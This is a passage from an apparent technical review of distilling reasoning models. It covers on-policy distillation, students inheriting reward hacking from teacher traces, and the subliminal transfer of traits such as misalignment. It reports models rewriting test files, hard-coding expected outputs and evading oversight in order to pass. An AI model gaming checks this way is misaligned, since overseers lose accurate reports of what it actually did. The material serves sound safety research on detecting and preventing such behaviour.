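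Fine-tuning on one randomly chosen correct rollout per problem worked worse than the usual method, by an average of 1.95 percentage points in mathematics and 4.44 in coding. This is probably because the rollouts come from every stage of the teacher's development, and early versions that reached a correct answer had not yet learned the behaviours that make the final version worth copying.

Tiwari and colleagues closed most of the gap by selecting the data in two stages. They first trained the student by SFT on problems that the teacher had always solved, using the correct attempt to which the teacher had given the highest probability. They then used Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) on problems that the teacher had solved only some of the time. DPO takes two responses to the same question and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed copy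 of the model. On average, the resulting students scored 0.37 points lower than conventionally distilled ones in mathematics and 0.89 points higher in coding. The two-stage method needed no new text from the teacher, which saved 58.3 million tokens in one of the mathematical experiments and 17.6 million in coding.

The SFT stage mattered most when the teacher's text was unfamiliar to the student. Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 4.3% on MATH-500 after DPO alone and 17.1% after both stages. The students had 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, and the teachers had 4 or 8 billion. Each configuration had only one training run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

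A student trained this way learns directly from the record of its teacher's reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the teacher's attempts that earned a reward and lowers that of the rest, without the student making any attempts itself. The record may also include shortcuts that the teacher later abandoned, because a filter for correct answers keeps them if they passed at the time.

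### Letting the teacher grade the student's own writing

On-policy distillation corrects the student on text that it wrote itself. The student answers a question, and the teacher reads the answer and computes how probable it would have found each token. The usual version treats the difference between the two models' log-probabilities as a score for the token:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

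In the earlier example, the teacher gave "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.1. If the student gives them 0.3 and 0.5, it gets a score of about +0.69 when it writes "so" and −1.61 when it writes "but". The update lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$ on average over the student's choices. This is the reverse of the divergence in ordinary distillation, and it penalises the student mainly for writing words to which the teacher gives low probability.

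The programming is nearly identical to that of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines took an existing reinforcement learning script and replaced the reward with this score. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, write the three methods as versions of one update that differ in who writes the text and how much weight each token gets:

| Method | Who writes the text | Weight of each token |
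|---|---|---|
| SFT on traces | Teacher | Always 1 |
| GRPO | Student | The advantage of the whole attempt |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The token's own score, $A_t$ |

On-policy distillation scores every token, which gives the student far more information than a single score for the whole attempt. Thinking Machines quotes figures from Qwen3's developers in which a student that started at 55.0% on AIME 2024 reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines' own student went from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps of on-policy distillation.

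This score does not depend on whether the answer is right, and outcomes influence training only through the teacher. Each token's score also does not depend on later tokens, so the update does not favour a token for what it leads to. In that respect, on-policy distillation is less outcome-based than SFT on filtered traces, even though it looks more like reinforcement learning.

Copying a teacher can pass on most of what it gained from outcome-based rewards. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, analyse on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning with the teacher as an implicit reward. In one experiment the student was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy on the AIME problems of 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, while the teacher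 scored 39.3%. The student therefore obtained nearly nine tenths of the teacher's gain, although no checker graded its answers during training.

The gain came from more reliably solving problems the student could already solve. Cui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of the 90 problems from the student both before and after training. For each problem that only the trained student had solved, they drew 768 more answers from the original student and checked the solutions by hand. This left no problem that only the trained student could solve. The original student had solved 73 problems at least once and the trained student 65, though the extra attempts gave the original an advantage.

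*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for this. In both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, the size of the update on a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. A teacher can therefore strengthen a step the student sometimes takes, but can do little in one update for a step the student almost never takes. SFT on the teacher's traces does not have this limitation, because it trains the student on the step whether or not the student would have taken it.

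In another experiment by Cui and colleagues, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter base model as the student, training collapsed even though the loss fell as smoothly as in the successful run. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

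The problem was present before training began. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's scores, the highest-scoring ones were unusually long and repetitive and almost never correct. This is probably because a sentence that has already been repeated several times is easy to predict, so the teacher gives another repetition a high probability even though it would not have started the loop. Thinking Machines gives a similar example, in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases that led to the mistake but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from those phrases.

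The collapse shows that a student can score well with its teacher without doing good work, so the teacher's score is open to reward hacking in the same sense as a test suite. Thinking Machines call this kind of score "unhackable" because a student that closely matches its teacher must behave in ways to which the teacher assigns high probability, but that claim is too strong. The hacking in this case was crude and easy to see, and it has so far appeared in small models working on mathematics.

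Two changes prevented most of the damage without changing the teacher. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already trained with SFT raised it to 16.4%, because that student seldom wrote the long, repetitive answers that the teacher scored too highly.

A teacher's token scores are only a rough guide to whether a student's answer will be correct. At many points in a student's answers, Armandpour and colleagues estimated which next tokens would most improve the chance of a correct answer, and compared these with the changes that a teacher's scores encouraged. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a reading test, the average was 0.058 in wrong answers and 0.001 in correct ones. Many of the teacher's corrections concern style, such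 as replacing "so" with "therefore", and these don't help a student that is already heading towards a correct answer.

A teacher also tends to limit how well its student can perform. Han and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. On-policy distillation averaged 47.7% on four mathematical tests and GRPO averaged 51.6%, whereas the Qwen3 figures ranked the two methods the other way round. Adding the two together did no better than GRPO alone. The best result, 55.4%, came from using rewards on problems where the student had some successes and some failures, and using the teacher only on problems where every attempt failed. For the problems it always failed, the student received the teacher's scores for its own attempts and also trained by SFT on correct traces that the teacher had written.

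## Whether students learn to cheat from their teachers' traces

If 1% of the traces that pass a developer's filter contain cheating, a student that copies them perfectly will cheat about 1% of the time. The developer might accept that rate, but many developers then train their students with reinforcement learning, which can turn cheating from a rare behavior into the usual one. Students may also pick up a tendency to cheat from traces in which the teacher considers a trick and then rejects it, and a filter that checks only results won't remove those traces.

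### A puzzle with editable tests

*Countdown-Code* turns Countdown, the number game from the earlier experiments on reasoning traces, into a small programming task. The model receives two Python files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other with a test function that checks whether the solution reaches the target and uses each number exactly once. The model must return both files, so it can change the puzzle or the test instead of solving the puzzle. Its instructions offer a reward only if the test passes and do not forbid editing the test.

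The researchers computed two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test file reports success, even if the model has rewritten the test. The true reward is 1 only if the solution is correct for the original puzzle. A response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as a hack. The researchers trained the models on the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only to measure how often the models cheated.

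The traces came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that returns a summary of its reasoning. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test so that any answer would pass, though nobody had asked it to cheat. The researchers kept the 15,599 traces with a proxy reward of 1, as a developer without access to the true reward would. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks.

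### From a few copied cheats to many

The researchers first trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, without any traces. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle.

They then fine-tuned those six on the traces for five passes before applying the same reinforcement learning. After SFT alone, the students hardly cheated. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B stopped producing correct solutions that they had been able to find, and both ended with hacking rates above 96%. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of the puzzles when it always chose the most probable next token, and on 85.0% when it sampled. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated. Something other than size may explain why the smaller models cheated less, because the researchers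 updated all of their parameters but only a small added set in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Another run with Qwen2.5-7B gives the best evidence that the copied cheats mattered. The researchers removed the cheating traces, fine-tuned the model on the rest and repeated the reinforcement learning. The loophole was still there, but cheating stayed near zero and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles.

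So few traces could have such a large effect because reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries. Each training step used 32 puzzles, with eight attempts at each. A student that cheats in 1.2% of attempts would produce about three cheats per step. If it cheated once in a million attempts, it would produce one about every 4,000 steps, which is several times the length of the run. A cheat is also reinforced most on a puzzle the student cannot otherwise solve. If one of the eight attempts cheats and the others fail, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of about +2.65.

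The traces also seem to have taught a particular way of cheating. In nearly all of its hacks, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without traces, changed the puzzle instead. Given the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96 and a target of 57, it found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175. These are different models, so the traces may not explain all of the contrast.

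### Why reinforcement learning amplified the cheating

Ideal reinforcement learning would not have changed the ratio of cheats to honest solutions, because under the formula given earlier for the best trade-off between reward and a KL penalty, two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds. If a student solves a puzzle 40% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, cheats should make up one in 41 of its passing answers however long it trains. The share of cheats among Qwen2.5-7B's passing answers ended up far from this prediction.

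Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation based on a network of about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the figure after training averaged 16.0% but varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose in all ten runs that used the same wrong answer for every problem, by an average of 60 percentage points.

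This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes it more likely on the others, and penalizing it makes it less likely. Rewriting the test function to always report success works on every Countdown puzzle, whereas the honest solution differs from puzzle to puzzle, so on this account reinforcement learning should amplify this kind of cheat most. Li and colleagues propose that differences in how widely a hack works explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning only preserves a model's existing hacks, while others find that it multiplies them. They have shown the mechanism only in their toy setting, but it fits the Countdown results well.

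Models can also learn to cheat without a teacher. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems and left it able to overwrite the function that ran the tests. It learned to do so in every run, within about 100 steps, with no examples or prompting. In the Countdown experiment, a Qwen3 model of the same size cheated on fewer than 20% of the puzzles even after it had copied cheating traces. Whether a model learns to cheat can therefore depend more on its training environment than on the traces it copies.

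*SimHack* (2026) supports this with data from 33 training recipes. When hacking took off depended on the recipe and on chance, as well as on how readily the model hacked at the start. Presenting problems from easy to hard made hacking worse, and making more attempts at each problem made it take off sooner. A developer who measures almost no cheating after SFT therefore can't conclude that there will be little after reinforcement learning.

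### How much cheating it takes

The Countdown researchers also varied the share of cheating traces while keeping the dataset at 2,000 traces. They fine-tuned three students with about 3 billion parameters each, then again trained them with reinforcement learning. The table shows where the students' hacking rates levelled off.

| Student | 100 cheating traces (5%) | 200 or 400 cheating traces (10% or 20%) |
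|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

All three students began to cheat later with the 5% share than with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached the same high rate of cheating with every share, so only the timing differed.

The share of cheating traces seems to matter more than their number. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B trained on about 190 cheats among 15,599 traces, and its cheating rate stayed below 20%. Here it trained on only 100 among 2,000, and the rate reached about 80%. This may be partly because a student trained on more honest traces gains less from cheating. The results for Qwen2.5-3B fit the same pattern. It cheated on about 60% of the puzzles when it went straight to reinforcement learning, more than after training on any of these mixtures. Training on mostly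 honest traces may therefore have reduced its cheating, even when up to 400 of the traces were cheats.

SFT alone can pass on cheating when the examples are mostly cheats. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning models to hack on tasks where this would do minor harm raised successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the test tasks were not very different from the training tasks. Still, the near-zero cheating rates after SFT in the Countdown experiment probably reflect how rare cheats were in the traces.

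### Whether the cheating spreads to other tasks

The Countdown researchers tested three of their models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another language model then looked for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated in these ways rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after SFT and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after SFT but reached 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from the LeetCode site, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

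These models had learned to rewrite the test on Countdown puzzles, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the expected outputs, so they had learned something broader than a single memorised trick. However, the HumanEval prompt closely resembled the training prompt. Both presented a solution file and a test file and promised a reward only if the test passed. The result shows that the tendency to cheat carries over to new problems in a familiar format, but it doesn't show how the models would behave in ordinary programming work.

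### Keeping the cheats out

Removing the cheating traces before SFT worked well for Qwen2.5-7B, but it required a reliable way to identify them. This is easy in Countdown-Code because every hack changes either the test or the puzzle's numbers and target, so comparing the files with the originals reveals it. The researchers also tried to reduce cheating during reinforcement learning in models already trained on the cheating traces. Reducing the reward for detected hacks helped, and the largest penalty lowered cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Telling the model not to modify the test also suppressed cheating, but the stricter of two warnings made it stop solving puzzles altogether.

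Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, instead continued to reward imitation during reinforcement learning. They trained a second model to distinguish the student's outputs from a set of demonstrations, and multiplied the student's test result by the second model's estimate of the probability that the output was a demonstration. A trick that is common in the student's outputs but rare in the demonstrations makes those outputs easier to identify, which lowers their reward. The method therefore discourages the growth in cheating that occurred in the original experiment. On Countdown-Code, it raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with very little hacking, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same flawed test collapsed into cheating.

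Some cheating leaves no visible sign in the trace. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics problem whose correct answer also appears in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. The model wrote a plausible derivation of this answer but failed the problem when the number was missing. A filter for correct answers would keep the trace, and a reader might well approve of the reasoning.

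Wang and colleagues detect cheating from how a trace would change a model during SFT. They compute this change for a few layers of the network, compress it, and sort the traces into two groups so that traces in the same group cause similar changes. A strong language model then inspects 16 traces from each group to decide which group contains the cheating. On programming problems, the method scored about 80% on F1, which combines the share of cheats a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A language model that only read the reasoning scored about 10%. When Wang and colleagues used the method to choose traces for fine-tuning, the resulting models cheated less and did better on the real task.

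### Honest answers with hints of cheating

Removing every cheating solution from the training data may not stop a student from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025), a model hacked more after fine-tuning on only honest solutions. The problems asked for a short Python function and showed several tests, one of which expected a wrong output. For example, if the function was supposed to find the smallest of three numbers, one test expected 20 for the input 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating that input as a special case, which counted as a hack.

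The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any hacks that remained. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction removed.

They call this re-contextualisation because the model writes its answers in one context and learns from them in another. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same kind of honest examples but left the instruction in.

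The copy trained with the instruction hacked less than the original model on new problems of the same type, as expected after training on honest answers. The copy trained without the instruction hacked significantly more than the original, at close to the rate of a model trained in the ordinary way on only hacks. The model trained on only hacks with the instruction removed hacked the most.

The reasoning before the answers offers a likely explanation. A language model checked the 146 traces and found that 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% identified one as wrong. In the example of the smallest number, the trace included the idea of adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test and then returned the true minimum. Most of the data looked much less suspicious. The researchers read ten traces chosen at random and judged two clearly suspicious, one borderline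 and seven innocent.

Training other models on GPT-4o-mini's traces brings the experiment closer to ordinary distillation. After training without the instruction, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. The researchers did not expect subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that shows no sign of it, to work between different models, so they concluded that the visible content of the reasoning explained at least part of the effect.

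### The dispute over the cause

Readers of the post disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called it a known technique, in which a developer trains a model on outputs written under a prompt so that it behaves as if the prompt were always there. On this view, even the honest answers written under the instruction carry some of its influence. Another replied that the researchers had thrown away the examples in which the instruction succeeded, which makes the outcome less obvious.

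Another objection was that discarding hacks may leave mostly problems that are hard to hack. On such problems, talking about the tests is the closest a model can come to hacking, so the training could still push it toward hacking. The researchers answered that, with ten attempts at each problem, they could often find an honest solution even where hacks were common. The critic thought the objection would still hold if they had kept all the honest solutions rather than one per problem.

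Some readers suspected that the language model judging the solutions had missed some hacks. Azarbal had checked many of the 146 examples by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. The team also first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs, so no judge was needed. A few unnoticed hacks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

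The comparison with training on hacks is weaker than it seems because the training data in that run kept the instruction to pass the tests. The model could therefore learn to hack when told to and behave normally otherwise. This would keep its hacking rate low, making it easier for the re-contextualised model to match. One reader also questioned the claim that training and testing used the same distribution, since the researchers filtered out the hacks only in training.

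*Countdown-Code* includes nearly the reverse of this experiment. During reinforcement learning, the researchers told two models that they could override the test, and the models did so almost every time. When the researchers removed this hint after training, the cheating almost disappeared. In both experiments, explaining the behaviour in the prompt seems to have tied the behaviour to that prompt. When Azarbal and colleagues removed the explanation before training, the model learned to think about special cases without being told to.

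Turner thought the result supported the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. But the experiment did not establish that the reasoning caused the effect. Several readers proposed training on the answers alone, or on the answers with rewritten reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that both experiments would be valuable. Azarbal also predicted that halving the number of traces that mention the tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. That difference would suggest that the reasoning matters most when the teacher and student are different models.

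The clean traces in the Countdown experiment did not have this problem, even though reinforcement learning followed. Nothing in o4-mini's prompt encouraged cheating, and the model cheated mainly when it was stuck, so removing the hacks probably also removed most of the reasoning about them. A teacher that often considers tricks and then decides against them would be harder to filter. Azarbal and colleagues say that re-contextualisation is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, but they worry that any training that makes a model think more about hacking could have a similar effect, however well the developer detects hacks.

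### A tendency to cheat and a standing goal

A student that rewrites the test in 96% of its attempts has a strong disposition to cheat, but it does not necessarily have a goal that lasts beyond the prompt. The prompt gave it a goal by promising a reward for a passing test, and rewriting the test is an effective way to get that reward. *Countdown-Code* also distinguishes reward hacking, which requires only a loophole, from scheming, which requires strategic deception in pursuit of some other aim. It leaves open whether copying cheats could also lead to scheming.

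The evidence is mixed on how much the disposition to cheat depends on the prompt. Two models almost stopped cheating when the researchers removed the hint about overriding the test, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of passing tests by any means. Yet models trained without that hint also cheated on HumanEval, where they found a new method. A general aim of making tests pass would explain this, but so would a habit triggered by prompts of this form. All of these hacks also took place within a single response, so no student had the chance to give up something now to pass a later test.

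A longer agentic task would be a better test. Suppose a developer asks a student to reorganise a project's documentation and doesn't mention tests or rewards. If the student weakened the project's tests anyway, and did so more often than a student trained on the same traces without the cheats, that would be evidence that it had acquired a standing goal from its teacher.

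## Whether traits pass through data that does not show them

Most ways of keeping bad habits out of a student model depend on finding and removing the traces that contain them. These methods could fail to stop subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first reported the effect and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

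### Owls and numbers

Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every output that contained anything but numbers in the required format. They fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest, without the owl instruction. When asked its favourite animal, this student chose owls much more often than before the fine-tuning. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

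The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning traces. In the experiment closest to reasoning distillation, the teacher had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. It solved mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only traces that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. A student trained on these traces still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

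Cloud and colleagues checked whether the trait transferred because their filters had missed signs of it. They asked language models to classify the data, gave models the data as examples in a prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Cloud and colleagues warn that a teacher that hacks rewards could pass on the tendency through traces that look harmless. However, their teachers got their traits from prompts or fine-tuning, and the traits were mostly simple preferences, so the experiments don't show how readily a tendency learned from outcome-based rewards would transfer.

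### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. If the teacher then changes slightly, one small step of training the student to imitate its outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the training uses.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. Let $J$ be the table of numbers that describes how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes a little. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

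$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all if the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. The training data enters only through $J$, and the result holds for any $J$. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small gradient step that lowered some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

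For example, suppose a model has two weights and the teacher has changed them by 1 and 2. On the training data, raising the first weight by one unit raises the output by 3, and raising the second by one unit lowers it by 1, so the teacher's output has risen by $3 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 1$. To match it, the student changes its weights in proportion to 3 and −1. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is still positive because it is proportional to the same sum.

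Training a language model to match probabilities adds a weighting to the sum but does not make it negative. SFT on sampled text follows the same direction only on average. The theorem does not strictly cover rejection sampling, which changes the target.

### From one step to a full training run

The theorem covers only one training step, and training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens after the first step, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three more with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It ended up recognising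 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

At about 78% of steps, the update that improved the student's imitation also improved its recognition of digits. The directions that improved imitation and digit recognition were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small overlap accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap from every update, the student matched the three outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits.

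Starting from the same weights does not guarantee that a student picks up much from its teacher. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students did better as the teacher moved away from the shared weights, but only up to a point, beyond which the approximation behind the theorem broke down. Thousands of steps of reinforcement learning can move a teacher far from the shared weights, so the theorem alone does not predict how much a student will pick up from a reasoning teacher.

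Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained a model on both digits and pictures of clothes, then made a teacher by training a copy of that model to confuse trousers with sandals. In a very small ordinary network, a student trained only on the teacher's answers about digits acquired about 41% of the confusion. In networks designed for images, the student acquired almost none, because learning the confusion had barely changed the teacher's answers about digits.

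### What the student picks up

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete account for language models. As a model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that an instruction to love cats caused in a teacher's activations, and used it as a steering vector.

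When they cancelled the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they replaced the instruction with the vector, students still acquired the preference. Fine-tuning on the numbers had produced a similar shift in the student, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect. On this account, the vector changes what the model writes about cats and, as a side effect, which numbers it writes. The student learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers, and so it also acquires the preference.

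This would explain why some traits don't transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model prefer those animals, and students did not acquire the preferences either. It would also explain why transfer is harder between different models, since the same concept has different side effects in each.

The side effect can be as simple as a change in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then filled new lists with numbers drawn independently at those frequencies. Trained on these new lists, students from the Pythia family of small models still acquired 40–92% of the preference they got from the real lists. For OLMo models, the figure was only 5–36%, so more of the signal there must have been in how the numbers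 depended on one another or on the prompt.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector if their teacher was steered with one, but not if the teacher received its trait from a prompt. It also reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in one model and 1.8 times as strong in another.

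Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their tests, transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained whole models. Tang and colleagues later found transfer when they trained the whole of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA is not necessary for it.

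Transfer also depended on the prompt. A student of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) used in training. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. The preference therefore looks more like a habit triggered by the prompt than a standing goal.

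### How much gets through

The strength of transfer varies by model. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues steered two teachers to different degrees, trained students only on benign data and tested them on 100 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. For Llama-2, the ratio of transferred behaviour was between 0.25 and 0.32 once steering passed a threshold. For Qwen2.5, it rose more gradually, to as much as 0.61. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference.

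More data can make the transfer stronger and more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on lists of numbers from teachers that each favoured one of 16 animals. With 1,000 lists, students' preference for the teacher's animal increased more than their preference for any alternative in only two of the 16 cases. A student whose teacher favoured tigers might favour lions instead. With 40,000 lists, the teacher's animal gained most in 14 cases. The effect also grew with the number of different lists when the total amount of training stayed fixed, so extra repetition does not explain it.

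Dong and colleagues then instructed a teacher to be evil and again had it write only numbers. The proportion of unsafe answers from its students, as judged by language models, rose with the amount of data:

| Training data | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Numbers from a teacher without the instruction | 2.0% |
| 10,000 lists from the evil teacher | 10.7% |
| 20,000 lists | 23.0% |
| 40,000 lists | 33.7% |

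Human judges gave similar figures. Ability can pass this way too, since students got better at school mathematics by training on numbers from a teacher that had practised it. A developer who tests a student trained on a small sample of the teacher's data may therefore miss a trait that appears after training on the full set. But a teacher told to be evil probably has a much stronger trait than one that occasionally cheats, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary teachers.

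Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning would not necessarily stop traits from passing this way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with a favourite animal scored a student's outputs during GRPO. The student's preferences shifted measurably towards the judge's in 18 of 48 combinations of student, judge and task. The effect was small. As an example, the paper gives a change of about 7% in the relative likelihood of two animal names.

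### Different base models and R1's students

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights. These results fit the theorem, which gives no guarantee if the starting weights differ.

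Later work shows that shared weights make transfer much stronger but are not essential. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of models that differed in starting weights, the order or content of pre-training data, size or architecture. The table shows how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student. The last column shows the typical increase in successful runs.

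| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
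| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some runs also showed large effects that the median does not reflect. In one run, a student with a different data order and different starting weights (the random numbers with which pre-training begins) gained 61.1 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would try to avoid.

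Traits passed between different models more easily in on-policy distillation. The preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some from different families. The student's text never mentioned bears, but the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token, including "bear". Removing animal names from the comparison between the two models' probabilities greatly reduced the transfer. Much of the transfer therefore came through probabilities that a student trained on written traces does not receive.

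These findings suggest that R1's smaller students inherited few of the traits that its traces did not show. Their Qwen and Llama base models were much smaller than R1's, so they could not have had the same starting weights, and the theorem does not apply. The students also trained only on text, which is the weaker channel for such traits.

Transfer between model families can be weak without being absent, and Dong and colleagues found that more data strengthened it. DeepSeek's dataset had about 20 times as many examples as their largest experiment with animals. They also told a Qwen teacher that it was some other model, such as Claude or GPT, and trained a Gemma student on the teacher's numbers. Each of the five identities they tried became the student's most likely answer with 100,000 examples or fewer. Nobody has tested R1's students for traits of this kind. Traits visible in R1's traces,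 such as reasoning about how to pass a test, can reach a student whatever its base model.

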